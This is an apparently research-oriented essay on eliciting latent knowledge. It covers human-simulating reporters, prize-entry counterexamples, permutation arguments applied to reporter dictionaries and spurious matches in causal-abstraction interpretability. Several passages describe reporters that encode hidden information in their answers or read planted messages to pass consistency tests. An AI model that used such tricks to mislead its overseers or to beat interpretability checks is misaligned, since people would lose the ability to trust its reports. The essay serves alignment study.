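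The intended correspondence does worse on this test because it translates the disguised soup as soup, which in the human's model grows, shrinks and emits gliders at random. If soup has a 90% chance of keeping the same count from one picture to the next, the chance of it doing so a hundred times in a row is about one in 38,000. A method that favours translations the human would find probable would therefore choose c*. Where the human's model is badly wrong, the right translation will often break that model's rules.

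### What the prize entries tried

The Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It found a counterexample to each of the main approaches, usually by assuming that human simulation was much simpler and faster than direct translation.

Several entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, and proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed. Given a cat video, it might read some irrelevant digits from the state and use them to draw one history from the human's beliefs, and so answer "real cat" 98% of the time and "fake cat" 2% of the time. If the human's estimate of tampering is right, a direct translator also answers "fake cat" 2% of the time. But the random reporter catches only about one in fifty cases of tampering.

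Many entrants therefore asked for answers that another AI could use, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers seem useless for that, but a reporter could encode information in its choice of words. If the designers fix the wording, it can encode the information in its answers about facts that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center replied that designers could avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but that people also cannot tell from the footage whether someone has tampered with the camera.

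Abram Demski's entry lets the reporter define the missing f′. To ask what would happen if the diamond were gone, the designers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer into "gone". Then they rerun the later parts of the prediction and ask people whether the reporter's other answers make sense. A human simulator should do badly on this test, because changing the footage does not change what caused it.

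A bad reporter could pass this test by checking one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. The smallest change that makes the reporter answer "gone" would then be a short message written in that part. The reporter would read the message and describe what a person would expect in a world without the diamond. Because the test judges the reporter using a change chosen with that same reporter, one that relies on such a message can give consistent answers without describing the predictor's world.

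Other entries trained a series of reporters as the predictor grew, so that each reporter would need only a small adjustment. This might keep an honest reporter honest, unless the predictor acquires a second, very different way of representing the world. The new representation could require a whole new translator, and adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stored them.

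### Concepts that people lack

Even the intended correspondence leaves out things that the human's model doesn't include. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, c can translate an infection only as "Alice is sick", with no cause. Tiny machines that people have no concept of could be taking over the world while c translates the situation as "humans are in control".

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but later worried more about corrupted observations. He reasoned that events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand. If people stay safe and can think clearly, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then decide what to do. If the machines nudge people's brains towards making paperclips, each nudge may look random, but the AI can still report that together they favour paperclips. He held this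 view tentatively, and it assumes that people have aligned AIs as capable as the ones causing trouble.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore requires only "narrow elicitation", which means correct answers to questions that are already clear to people. Suppose tiny machines control Bob's neurons. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he answers "seven", a reporter may call the answer random. If she asks for the capital of France and the machines make him answer "Paris", a reporter must not say that he answered this way because he learned it at school, since people have a definite idea of how Bob knows such things and that idea would be false here.

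Christiano and colleagues concede that this doesn't cover subtle manipulation. In their example, a ten-second advertisement leads someone to devote their life to paperclips five years later, although nothing along the way looks wrong. They suggest comparing many futures that looked equally good at the start, such as ones where the person saw other advertisements. If the person ends up devoted to paperclips in only one of them, that outcome is suspect. This seems sensible, but the AI would have to predict how each future would have gone, and they are unsure whether anyone could get such predictions. Christiano's optimism about alien concepts depends partly on solving this open problem.

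### Can a few clear answers settle every case?

Some researchers responded to the ELK report by asking what would follow if someone solved the problem. They imagined a method that could learn from a limited set of easy cases, would never answer "yes" when the truth was "no", and would correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the set. The designers could add that case to the set and run the method again. Repeating this would eventually yield a reporter that answered every case correctly.

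That result seemed too good to be true, because the easy cases contain only plain facts, while some of the later ones appear to depend on what people value. The researchers imagined an operation that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to its molecules. Every organ works, but the dog cannot live on any food on Earth and starves. Is the dog healthy? A diamond could be reflected the same way without losing anything its owner cares about. Reflection preserves the distances between the dog's parts, so the dog's internal structure does not show why reflection matters for a dog and not for a diamond. The researchers found no formal contradiction but suspected that an impossibility proof existed.

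One critic replied that the knowledge comes from the assumptions. Most of the argument's surprising conclusion is already contained in the assumptions that every case has a true answer and that the method never makes a mistake. Others pointed out that ELK excludes unclear cases. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" for the dog, and an AI could choose plans that avoid such cases.

These replies seem right about the impossibility argument, but the reporter still has to recognise ambiguity. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would call the dog healthy without hesitation. The researchers also suspected that a weaker safety condition would lead to the same conclusion, which is doubtful if the chance of error adds up. A method with a 0.1% chance of error in each round would have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds without one.

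### Evaluators who make mistakes

In the ELK report, the AI has unfamiliar concepts and people can also misread what they see. Friedl and colleagues separate these two difficulties by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables. The intended correspondence then matches each variable to itself, but their impossibility theorem still holds.

The theorem assumes that training doesn't favor any agent over another that performs equally well. If the human and the AI share variables, a bias toward simple reporters might be enough to select the honest one, since its map leaves every variable unchanged, which is about as simple as a map can be. That bias becomes unreliable when the concepts differ and c gets long. Friedl and colleagues leave this case open, and ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model.

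They also prove a stronger result, that every agent that earns the most reward is dishonest if the evaluators make mistakes in training that the AI can predict. Suppose the training data include videos from hacked cameras, and people label those videos "cat". An AI that can recognise the hack earns the most reward by answering "cat", so c does worse than c*. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the AI cannot predict them.

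Lang and Forré use people's predictable mistakes to learn what they want. If the designers know what a person believed when giving feedback, they can apply the feedback to that believed situation instead of the real one. For example, if a person praises a fake cat that they believe is real, the designers can count it as praise for a real cat.

In one of their examples, a reviewer rates pieces of code. Suppose the reviewer gives one point for valid code and takes off five for a security hole. One valid piece has a hole that the reviewer misses, so it gets 1. If the reviewer never notices a hole in any piece, the ratings give no evidence of how the reviewer judges holes, and an AI could conclude that the reviewer likes them. But if the reviewer notices a hole in another valid piece, that piece gets −4. The difference between the two ratings shows that a hole lowers the rating by five points,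 so the designers can correct the first rating from 1 to −4 without the reviewer ever finding the mistake.

Lang and Forré prove that such a correction is possible if the features of every possible situation are weighted sums of the features that the person believed were present in the examples. The person can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, but if they never recognise a kind of harm in any example, the examples may not determine its value. A trick that no human could understand, like the worst cases in the ELK report, could be such a harm.

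The method also needs a model of the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal features and prompting the model to consider each example as a typical human evaluator would. This could work without an explicit list of human concepts if some linear map translates the AI's features into the human's and also reproduces the human's mistaken beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. A prompt may change what an AI writes without changing its internal representation of the example, which the correction depends on.

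## The permutation argument, or true sentences about the wrong objects

The corridor that fits equally well when mirrored is one case of a problem philosophers have discussed for almost a century. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that physics can tell us only the structure of the world we don't perceive. We know what a high note sounds like, but we know only that the physical causes of notes form a series matching the series of pitches. The mathematician Max Newman thought such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

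### Any structure fits any collection

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, defines when two systems have the same structure. A set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if there is a one-to-one pairing of their members such that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners stand in S. The relations don't have to resemble each other. For example, a group of people related by acquaintance has the same structure as a sheet of dots, one per person, with lines joining the acquainted pairs.

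Now suppose we know only that some relation gives a collection a certain structure. A cup, a pen, a key, a stamp and a candle can have the structure of the five-cell corridor, wherever they are in the house. We list them in any order and count two objects as "next to" each other if they are neighbours on the list. There are 120 orders, and reversing an order leaves the neighbours the same, so 60 different relations give these objects the corridor's structure. Knowing that some such relation exists therefore tells us only that there are five objects. Newman objected that physics, as Russell describes it, amounts to the same kind of statement about the whole world.

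Excluding relations like "next to on my list" as not real doesn't help Russell's defender much. Newman calls such relations fictitious, meaning that their only property is that they hold between the objects they hold between. But once we know one structure that the world has, we can name its objects by their places in it, then use the names to define further relations. Newman imagines four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a pattern that links a to each of the others and makes no other links. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces exactly this pattern without being a list. The defender would then have to say that some relations are important and others trivial, but we have no basis for ranking them if we know only which objects they link.

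Newman's solution is to admit that we know at least one relation directly. He suggests "causal proximity", which holds between events that happen close together or overlap. This relation would serve as an anchor, but Russell would then have to explain why we can't know others directly too. De Blanc made the same concession when he let actions and sensor readings keep their labels. Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928. Readers usually take the letter as an admission of defeat, but Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text is missing a crucial "not".

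### Changing what the words refer to

Newman asked which relations a fixed set of objects could have. The philosopher Hilary Putnam instead changed what words refer to while keeping the sentences the same.

Logicians treat a theory as a set of sentences. An interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate, such as "is Jamaican". If every sentence in the theory is true under an interpretation, that interpretation is a model of the theory. This sense of "model" differs from the one in "world model".

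The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives a three-sentence theory about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. A child thinks "Bolt" means Gatlin, "Powell" means Bolt and "Gatlin" means Powell. She also thinks "Jamaican" describes whoever is in the outside or middle lane, where Gatlin and Bolt are standing. She agrees with all three sentences, and they are true as she understands them, but each is about the wrong man. The theory can also be true of numbers, for example if "Bolt", "Powell" and "Gatlin" refer to 3, 5 and 4, and "Jamaican" means odd.

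The general recipe starts with any shuffling π of the objects. A name that used to refer to x now refers to π(x), and a new relation R* replaces each old relation R:

R* = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) is in R}.

Suppose x stands in R to y. Under the new interpretation, the sentence stating this is about π(x) and π(y), and it is still true because R* contains that pair. If x does not stand in R to y, R* lacks the pair and the sentence stays false. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "every" also keep their truth values, because those depend on the truth values of simpler sentences and the permutation neither adds nor removes objects. *Model-theory v. fictionalism* calls this result the Permutation Theorem.

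Putnam's best-known version of the argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, extends it to every possible world. He defines "cat*" and "mat*" so that cats* are cherries and mats* are trees in the actual world, yet "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat* is on a mat*" have the same truth value in every possible world.

He gets this result by making the definitions depend on circumstances. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees, so both sentences are true. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats, so both sentences are again true. If no cat is on a mat, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks, so both sentences are false. The word "on" means the same throughout. Knowing whether the sentence is true in every conceivable situation is therefore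 not enough to work out that "cat" refers to cats.

### A diamond in a vault and an egg in a box

Suppose a diamond is in a vault, an egg is in a box, and nobody has recorded anything else about them. We now swap what "diamond" and "egg" refer to, and do the same for "vault" and "box". "The diamond is in the vault" is now about the egg and the box, and it is still true. "The egg is in the box" is also still true, but it is now about the diamond and the vault.

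The swap only exchanges the two pairs that "in" links, so the word keeps its ordinary meaning and the swap is a symmetry. An agent with the goal of keeping the diamond in the vault could guard an egg instead, and both sentences would be consistent with its reading of the goal.

Now put a gold bar in the vault, and leave the bar out of the swap.

| Sentence | Meaning after the swap | With the ordinary "in" | With a redefined "in" |
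|---|---|---|---|
| **The diamond is in the vault** | The egg is in the box | True | True |
| **The egg is in the box** | The diamond is in the vault | True | True |
| **The gold bar is in the vault** | The gold bar is in the box | False | True |

The swap now works only if "in" means something like "inside, except that the gold bar counts as in the box and not in the vault". A correspondence that depends on a definition like this is gerrymandered, like an electoral district drawn to get a particular result.

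Four objects can be shuffled in 24 ways, counting the one that moves nothing. All 24 preserve every sentence's truth value if we may redefine "in", but only that one and one other leave "in" unchanged. Adding the gold bar raises the total to 120 and breaks the second symmetry, but again only two shuffles leave "in" unchanged. One moves nothing, and the other swaps the diamond with the gold bar, since both are in the vault and the theory records no difference between them.

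Putnam's construction allows any permutation of the objects because it reinterprets all the relations to fit. De Blanc's method compares what the same action does in both models, so the only wrong mappings it can choose are symmetries and mappings that fit almost as well as the correct one. A method that could also choose what the relations mean would again allow any permutation.

### Training as a search for an interpretation

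In November 2022, an Alignment Forum contributor applied this argument to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted to train to reveal what a predictor knows. Earlier that year, Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) had also treated semantics, the assignment of meaning, as central to the problem.

In the contributor's version, the objects are the parts of the predictor's network, and the theory is the set of answers a human teacher gives during training. The reporter supplies the interpretation, a dictionary that links "diamond", "vault" and "in" to parts of the network. This map runs from human words to the AI's model, the opposite direction to de Blanc's φ. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, and a great many do. The intended one links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. The contributor calls the others scrambled models, and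 one of them might link "diamond" to the representation of eggs.

In this argument, the reporter is assumed to be honest. It looks up the words, reads the network and never changes what it finds, but its dictionary can still be wrong. In translation between two human languages, speakers of either one can object to mistakes. Here all the corrections come from the teacher, and nobody can ask the predictor whether the dictionary has captured its beliefs.

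Training may even select a scrambled dictionary when the teacher makes mistakes, just as it selects a human simulator when people mislabel hacked videos. If the predictor contains a model of the teacher, the dictionary could link "the diamond is in the vault" to the predictor's forecast of what the teacher will believe. The contributor calls this a second-hand simulator and thinks designers might discourage it by penalising reporters that rely on a small part of the network. That penalty fails if the predictor's model of people is spread widely through the network, or if the reporter reads the rest of the network without using what it reads.

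The contributor's more extreme case is the "Gödelizer", which predicts the teacher's answer, then constructs a dictionary that makes that answer true. The name comes from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, which proves that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some", has a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains how Putnam applied the theorem to an ideal theory that is consistent and implies that the world is infinite. By Gödel's theorem, the theory has a model, perhaps one made entirely of numbers. Other theorems provide a model of the same size as the world, and pairing its elements one-to-one with real objects gives an interpretation that makes the theory true of the world, whatever the world is like. A Gödelizer does much the same with the parts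 of a network.

A reporter that can already predict the teacher's answers has no obvious need to construct a dictionary. The contributor admits that constructing one anyway sounds contrived, but suggests that a network might learn to construct the dictionaries without predicting the answers as a separate step. Nobody had tested this. If training scores only the answers, an ordinary human simulator would get the same reward with less work, so Gödelizers are probably not the main practical danger. But they show that requiring a reporter to "translate" achieves little unless designers also restrict the dictionary.

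The contributor thinks that rewarding the reporter for what is actually true, instead of what is easy to check, would change the task. Someone would have to find out what is really in the vault, which for hard cases means automating science. A reporter trained this way would also hide the predictor's mistakes, since it would give the right answer where the predictor believed the wrong one. The contributor would settle for a reporter that tells people what the predictor believes. I think this is right as an account of translation, but the owner of the vault wants the diamond, not an accurate report of beliefs about it, so somebody still has to check the predictor.

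### How far more data goes

More training answers remove accidental matches quickly. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no features, each unrelated to the diamond and equally likely to be on or off. After ten answers about the diamond, about 977 features still match the teacher's answers by chance. After twenty, about one does, and after thirty, the chance that any does is roughly one in a thousand. A larger predictor needs more answers, but each extra answer halves the number of accidental matches on average.

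Data can also break the symmetry between the diamond and the egg. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the egg, the teacher reports that the diamond is gone, but the swapped dictionary implies that it is still there. The contributor expects enough scrutiny to break most such symmetries, since few physical things have exactly the same structure.

A feature that tracks the teacher's beliefs is different because it matches every answer for a reason, and so does a Gödelizer. After the theft, a Gödelizer can link "diamond" and "vault" to two parts of the network that make "The diamond is gone" true, just as Putnam's "cat*" changes its meaning with the circumstances. New answers cannot refute it, because it can build a new dictionary to fit each one. Requiring one fixed dictionary for all the answers would rule this out, but the contributor doubts that designers could easily enforce it. A penalty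 on computing time might make a Gödelizer reuse dictionaries without limiting it to one.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, makes a stronger claim about evidence, using the word "set" as the main example. Even if a theory includes all our beliefs, and the value of every measurable quantity is fixed at a dense grid of places and times, an unintended interpretation can still satisfy all of it. Adding what the instruments would have shown if someone had moved them doesn't rule out such interpretations, because one can match those facts too, and the phrase "would have shown" itself needs interpreting.

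### Preferring natural properties

David Lewis replied that natural properties, such as green, are better candidates for meanings than gerrymandered ones, such as Goodman's "grue". An interpretation that uses natural properties is therefore better than one that doesn't, even if both make the same sentences true.

Lewis's preference excludes the redefined "in", with its special exception for the gold bar. It does not exclude the original swap, which uses the ordinary "in" and the same four objects. Real diamonds and eggs differ in hardness, weight and much else, so a fuller theory would rule out that swap. But the fuller theory would not distinguish a family diamond from a perfect copy in an identical vault, and an owner may care a great deal which one the thief took.

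Naturalness fills the role that Newman thought "importance" could not. Newman objected that we cannot tell which unperceived relations are important. Lewis can answer that the world makes some properties natural whether or not we can tell which, and that an intended interpretation only needs to exist. That may be enough for a philosopher, but a training process has to select that interpretation. The nearest practical substitute for naturalness is a penalty on complexity, and what counts as complex depends on the features one starts with, as it did for Armstrong's natural refactorings. The property of looking safe to people also has no odd exceptions, so a preference for natural properties could easily leave the human simulator in place.

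### Is a rule about reference just more theory?

Another reply is that words refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to them. "Cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, led people to use the word. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. If we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to say 'cat'", a shuffled interpretation can also reinterpret "causes" and "refers" so that the new sentence is true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* outlines the same point, that causality no longer fixes what words refer to and becomes one more relation to interpret.

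Lewis and Michael Devitt object that making a description of a rule true is different from obeying the rule. The causal theory requires cats to stand in the right relation to the word "cat", not just a sentence about that relation to be true under some reading. Timothy Bays similarly argues that a philosopher who says what an intended model must be like is describing the model, not adding sentences for Putnam to interpret (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*).

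Michael Resnik found a gap in Putnam's argument. Putnam needs every condition on an interpretation to correspond to a sentence in the theory, so that an interpretation that makes all the sentences true meets all the conditions. But one condition is that the interpretation makes all the theory's sentences true. No sentence in the theory expresses this condition, because Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers side with Lewis and Resnik, although Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have since defended versions of Putnam's argument. By 2015, Putnam himself had given up the argument's conclusion and accepted that even a theory that is ideal as far as we can tell might be false.

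The distinction is easier to apply to a neural network than to human language as a whole. Suppose designers add the sentence "'Diamond' refers to the part of the network that diamonds activate" to the training answers. That sentence is just more theory, and a scrambled dictionary can satisfy it by changing what "activate" means. But the designers could also show the network diamonds, record which parts respond, and reject any dictionary that links "diamond" to other parts. The reporter can't reinterpret this test, because it isn't one of the sentences. The designers are still taking the meaning of their own words for granted. Putnam would object to that in a philosophical account of meaning, but the designers only need to translate their words, not explain how words get their meaning.

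### Following a term from its introduction

The test with diamonds depends on what currently causes part of the network to respond. In causal-historical theories of reference, which Saul Kripke made famous in the 1970s, reference also depends on how a word came into use. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. History can rule out true symmetries as well as gerrymandered readings. The family diamond and its perfect copy have the same properties, but only the original was there when the family named it.

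The contributor proposes doing the same for a predictor by interpreting it while it trains. If the designers know that pictures of cats come next, they can watch for the part of the network that starts to recognise cats, label it and follow it through later training. The reporter would learn from interpretability experts' answers to questions about particular parts of the network. It would also see each part's earlier states, its own earlier interpretations and the training data from before and after. If the experts make systematic mistakes, the reporter will copy them. A sudden reorganisation of the network could also break the link between earlier and later interpretations, although the contributor hopes no change would be so complete.

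*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a related, hoped-for method that begins by monitoring training to detect structure as it enters the model. It aims to estimate how the model will behave, not to write a dictionary, but it also depends on detecting structure when it first appears.

Even a complete history may not determine what a label refers to. Every cat in the training data appears as a picture of a cat, so the new part of the network could track either cats or pictures of cats from the start.

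A word's history can also lead back to more than one kind of thing. The contributor imagines someone in 1763 who keeps a lump of jade in a vault, a century before chemists found that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. The word's history doesn't settle whether the vault would still contain jade, because people had used the word for both minerals from the start.

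The contributor proposes that the reporter check the answer under each way people might later refine their concept. The answer is no if "jade" comes to mean jadeite, and yes if it comes to mean nephrite or both. Since these answers disagree, the reporter should say yes but warn that the answer leaves out something the questioner has no concept for. This resembles Armstrong's check for splintering and has a similar drawback. The further a predictor's knowledge goes beyond people's, the more of its answers will need the warning. People must then either trust plans they can't evaluate or limit the AI to plans they understand, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

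## Matching neural networks to algorithms when any network can be made to fit

A part of a neural network may respond to diamonds without affecting anything the network does. To find out whether the network uses that part, interpretability researchers change it and see whether the output changes as they expect. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test that compares the network with an algorithm people can understand. Here the algorithm is the old model, because people wrote it in their own terms, and the network is the new one. Wrong correspondences can pass this test too, although it looks much stricter than checking whether sentences are true.

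### Copying a value from one run into another

The algorithm calculates a series of variables, each from earlier ones, and the correspondence links parts of the network to those variables. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. They take the part that supposedly stores one variable, copy its value from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. They make the same substitution in the algorithm. If the correspondence is right, the network and the algorithm should give the same output, much as Christiano wanted translating and turning the camera to give the same result in either order.

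*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Suppose the base is AA BC and the source is DE FF. Each has exactly one matching pair, so the answer to both is "no". Copying the left-pair variable from the source into the base gives the algorithm "no match" for both pairs, the left from DE and the right from BC, so it answers "yes". Copying the corresponding part of the network should also make the network answer "yes", although it would answer "no" to either input alone.

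Other inputs can distinguish between algorithms. A second algorithm stores the first item and does all the comparing at the end. If the source is DD FG, copying the left-pair variable leaves the answer at "no", because DD matches just as AA does. Copying the first item instead turns the base into DA BC, where neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "yes".

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. When both answers are equally common, guessing scores 50%.

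Researchers also have to find the part to copy. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so they use an alignment map, φ, to rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) in new coordinates. They copy some of these coordinates from the source run and use the inverse map, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into activations. Unlike de Blanc's φ, this map is only the first step of the correspondence, and in the second step researchers read the algorithm's variables from the new coordinates.

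Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and trains φ until the interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Most allow only linear maps, and often only rotations, because they expect networks to store concepts as directions in activation space.

### A map that does the computing

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if φ can be any one-to-one map, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task.

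The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must be large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with one to spare in every layer. The network must also already solve the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. Under these conditions, each such algorithm can be matched perfectly to the network, however the network works.

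The proof constructs a φ that performs the algorithm's computation. Suppose we number the possible inputs. Since the layer's activations differ for every input, φ can rewrite them so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. With two coordinates, input 3 gets the code (3, 3) and input 8 gets (8, 8). Without an intervention, φ⁻¹ returns the original activations and the network runs as usual.

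When researchers copy the first coordinate from input 8 into a run on input 3, the code becomes (8, 3). No single input has this code, so φ⁻¹ can map it anywhere. The code is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer if it took one variable from input 8 and the rest from input 3. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to map the code to activations that make the network give that answer. A thousand inputs have 999,000 such mixed codes, and φ⁻¹ can map each one to suitable activations.

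The network contributes little except its ability to produce each output. This resembles the Gödelizer, which constructs a dictionary to fit any required answer, but here one fixed map handles every case. Requiring a fixed dictionary is therefore not enough if the dictionary can be arbitrarily complicated. Checking that the altered activations look normal would not help either. As long as some ordinary input leads to the required answer, φ⁻¹ can return activations arbitrarily close to the ones that input produces.

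### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps built from reversible neural networks and compared them with linear maps.

The first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the pairs task more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, so a researcher might have looked for the algorithm's variables in the earlier layers. With the flexible map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer.

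The flexible map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. The test items were new lists of random numbers, so the map could not have memorised them and must have done much of the comparing itself.

Every kind of map, even the flexible one, scored about 50% on the algorithm that stores the first item. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data to 1,000 examples, the flexible map fitted more than 99% of them, but with the full 1.28 million it never fitted more than 55%. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in their proof.

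The second task used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Maria and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to", where the answer is "Maria". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible map reached 100% on untrained versions of all four. The map did worse on the two smaller models after training than before, possibly because late training had made the information in them harder to reach.

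The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end. The linear scores roughly followed the model's own progress, which suggests they measured something about the model. But they were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned some of the task.

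### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Spurious correspondences can also come from sources other than flexible maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

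The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

They also worked in the other direction, first looking for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits, and each could be consistently read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings.

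A single neuron can be read in several ways, depending on which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 1.0 when only one is 1, and 2.3 when both are. If everything above 0.5 counts as 1, the neuron computes "or". If only values above 2 count as 1, it computes "and". Each reading is acceptable if the later neurons can be read in a way that fits it.

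The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but there was no clear further drop after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

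These totals include many cases where the same algorithm appears in a different place. If two groups of neurons always carry the same information, it may not matter which one a researcher picks. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for familiar inputs but less reassuring for an agent's goal, because the agent will look for situations in which its chosen part of the network takes a high value, and the explanations may disagree in some of them. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments.

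### Allowing only linear maps

The best evidence for restricting φ comes from networks that researchers had trained to use a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs. Let a, b and c be true when the first, second and third pairs match. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the first formula's steps in its second layer and another to store the second formula's steps there, then tested both formulas on each network. With linear maps, the scores in that layer were roughly as follows.

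| Network trained to use | Score for "(a and b) or (b and c)" | Score for "b and (a or c)" |
|---|---|---|
| **"(a and b) or (b and c)"** | 100% | 75% |
| **"b and (a or c)"** | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps picked out the right formula in both networks. With the flexible map, the difference almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the second.

Linear maps work well here because the researchers had made the networks store the steps in a simple form, which other networks may not do. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear search can miss a concept stored in a complicated way, while an unrestricted search can find any concept whether or not the network uses it. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how flexible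 the search should be.

Many researchers still use restricted maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes distributed alignment search as a search for a linear subspace.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce spurious matches. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output.

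Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another direction in the same layer encodes grammatical number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the model chooses "are" when this value is above 0. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular. With a suitable linear φ, an intervention adds the difference in gender values, which is 2, to the number value. Copying from "the woman" into "the man" then changes the number value from −1 to 1, and the model continues with "are". The test therefore supports an algorithm in which "the woman" takes a plural verb, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

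A rotation is weaker because it has to read and write along the same direction. At the best angle, 45 degrees, it adds half the difference in gender, which brings the number value only to 0, the boundary between "is" and "are". If the gender neuron's values were −2 and 2, a rotation would also work.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found the link from gender to verb number in a Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. A similar map in Llama 3.1 8B made a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model classified the sentence as positive or negative.

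Nobody would believe that gender determines verb number, but other spurious matches look like discoveries. For example, adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, while adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a network has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

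Two further checks suggest that it had found a parasite. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them. The researchers also tried making the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version scored at least 96.6%, although no sensible way of adding numbers works like that. The first check is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also store a real carry variable in a form that these maps cannot find.

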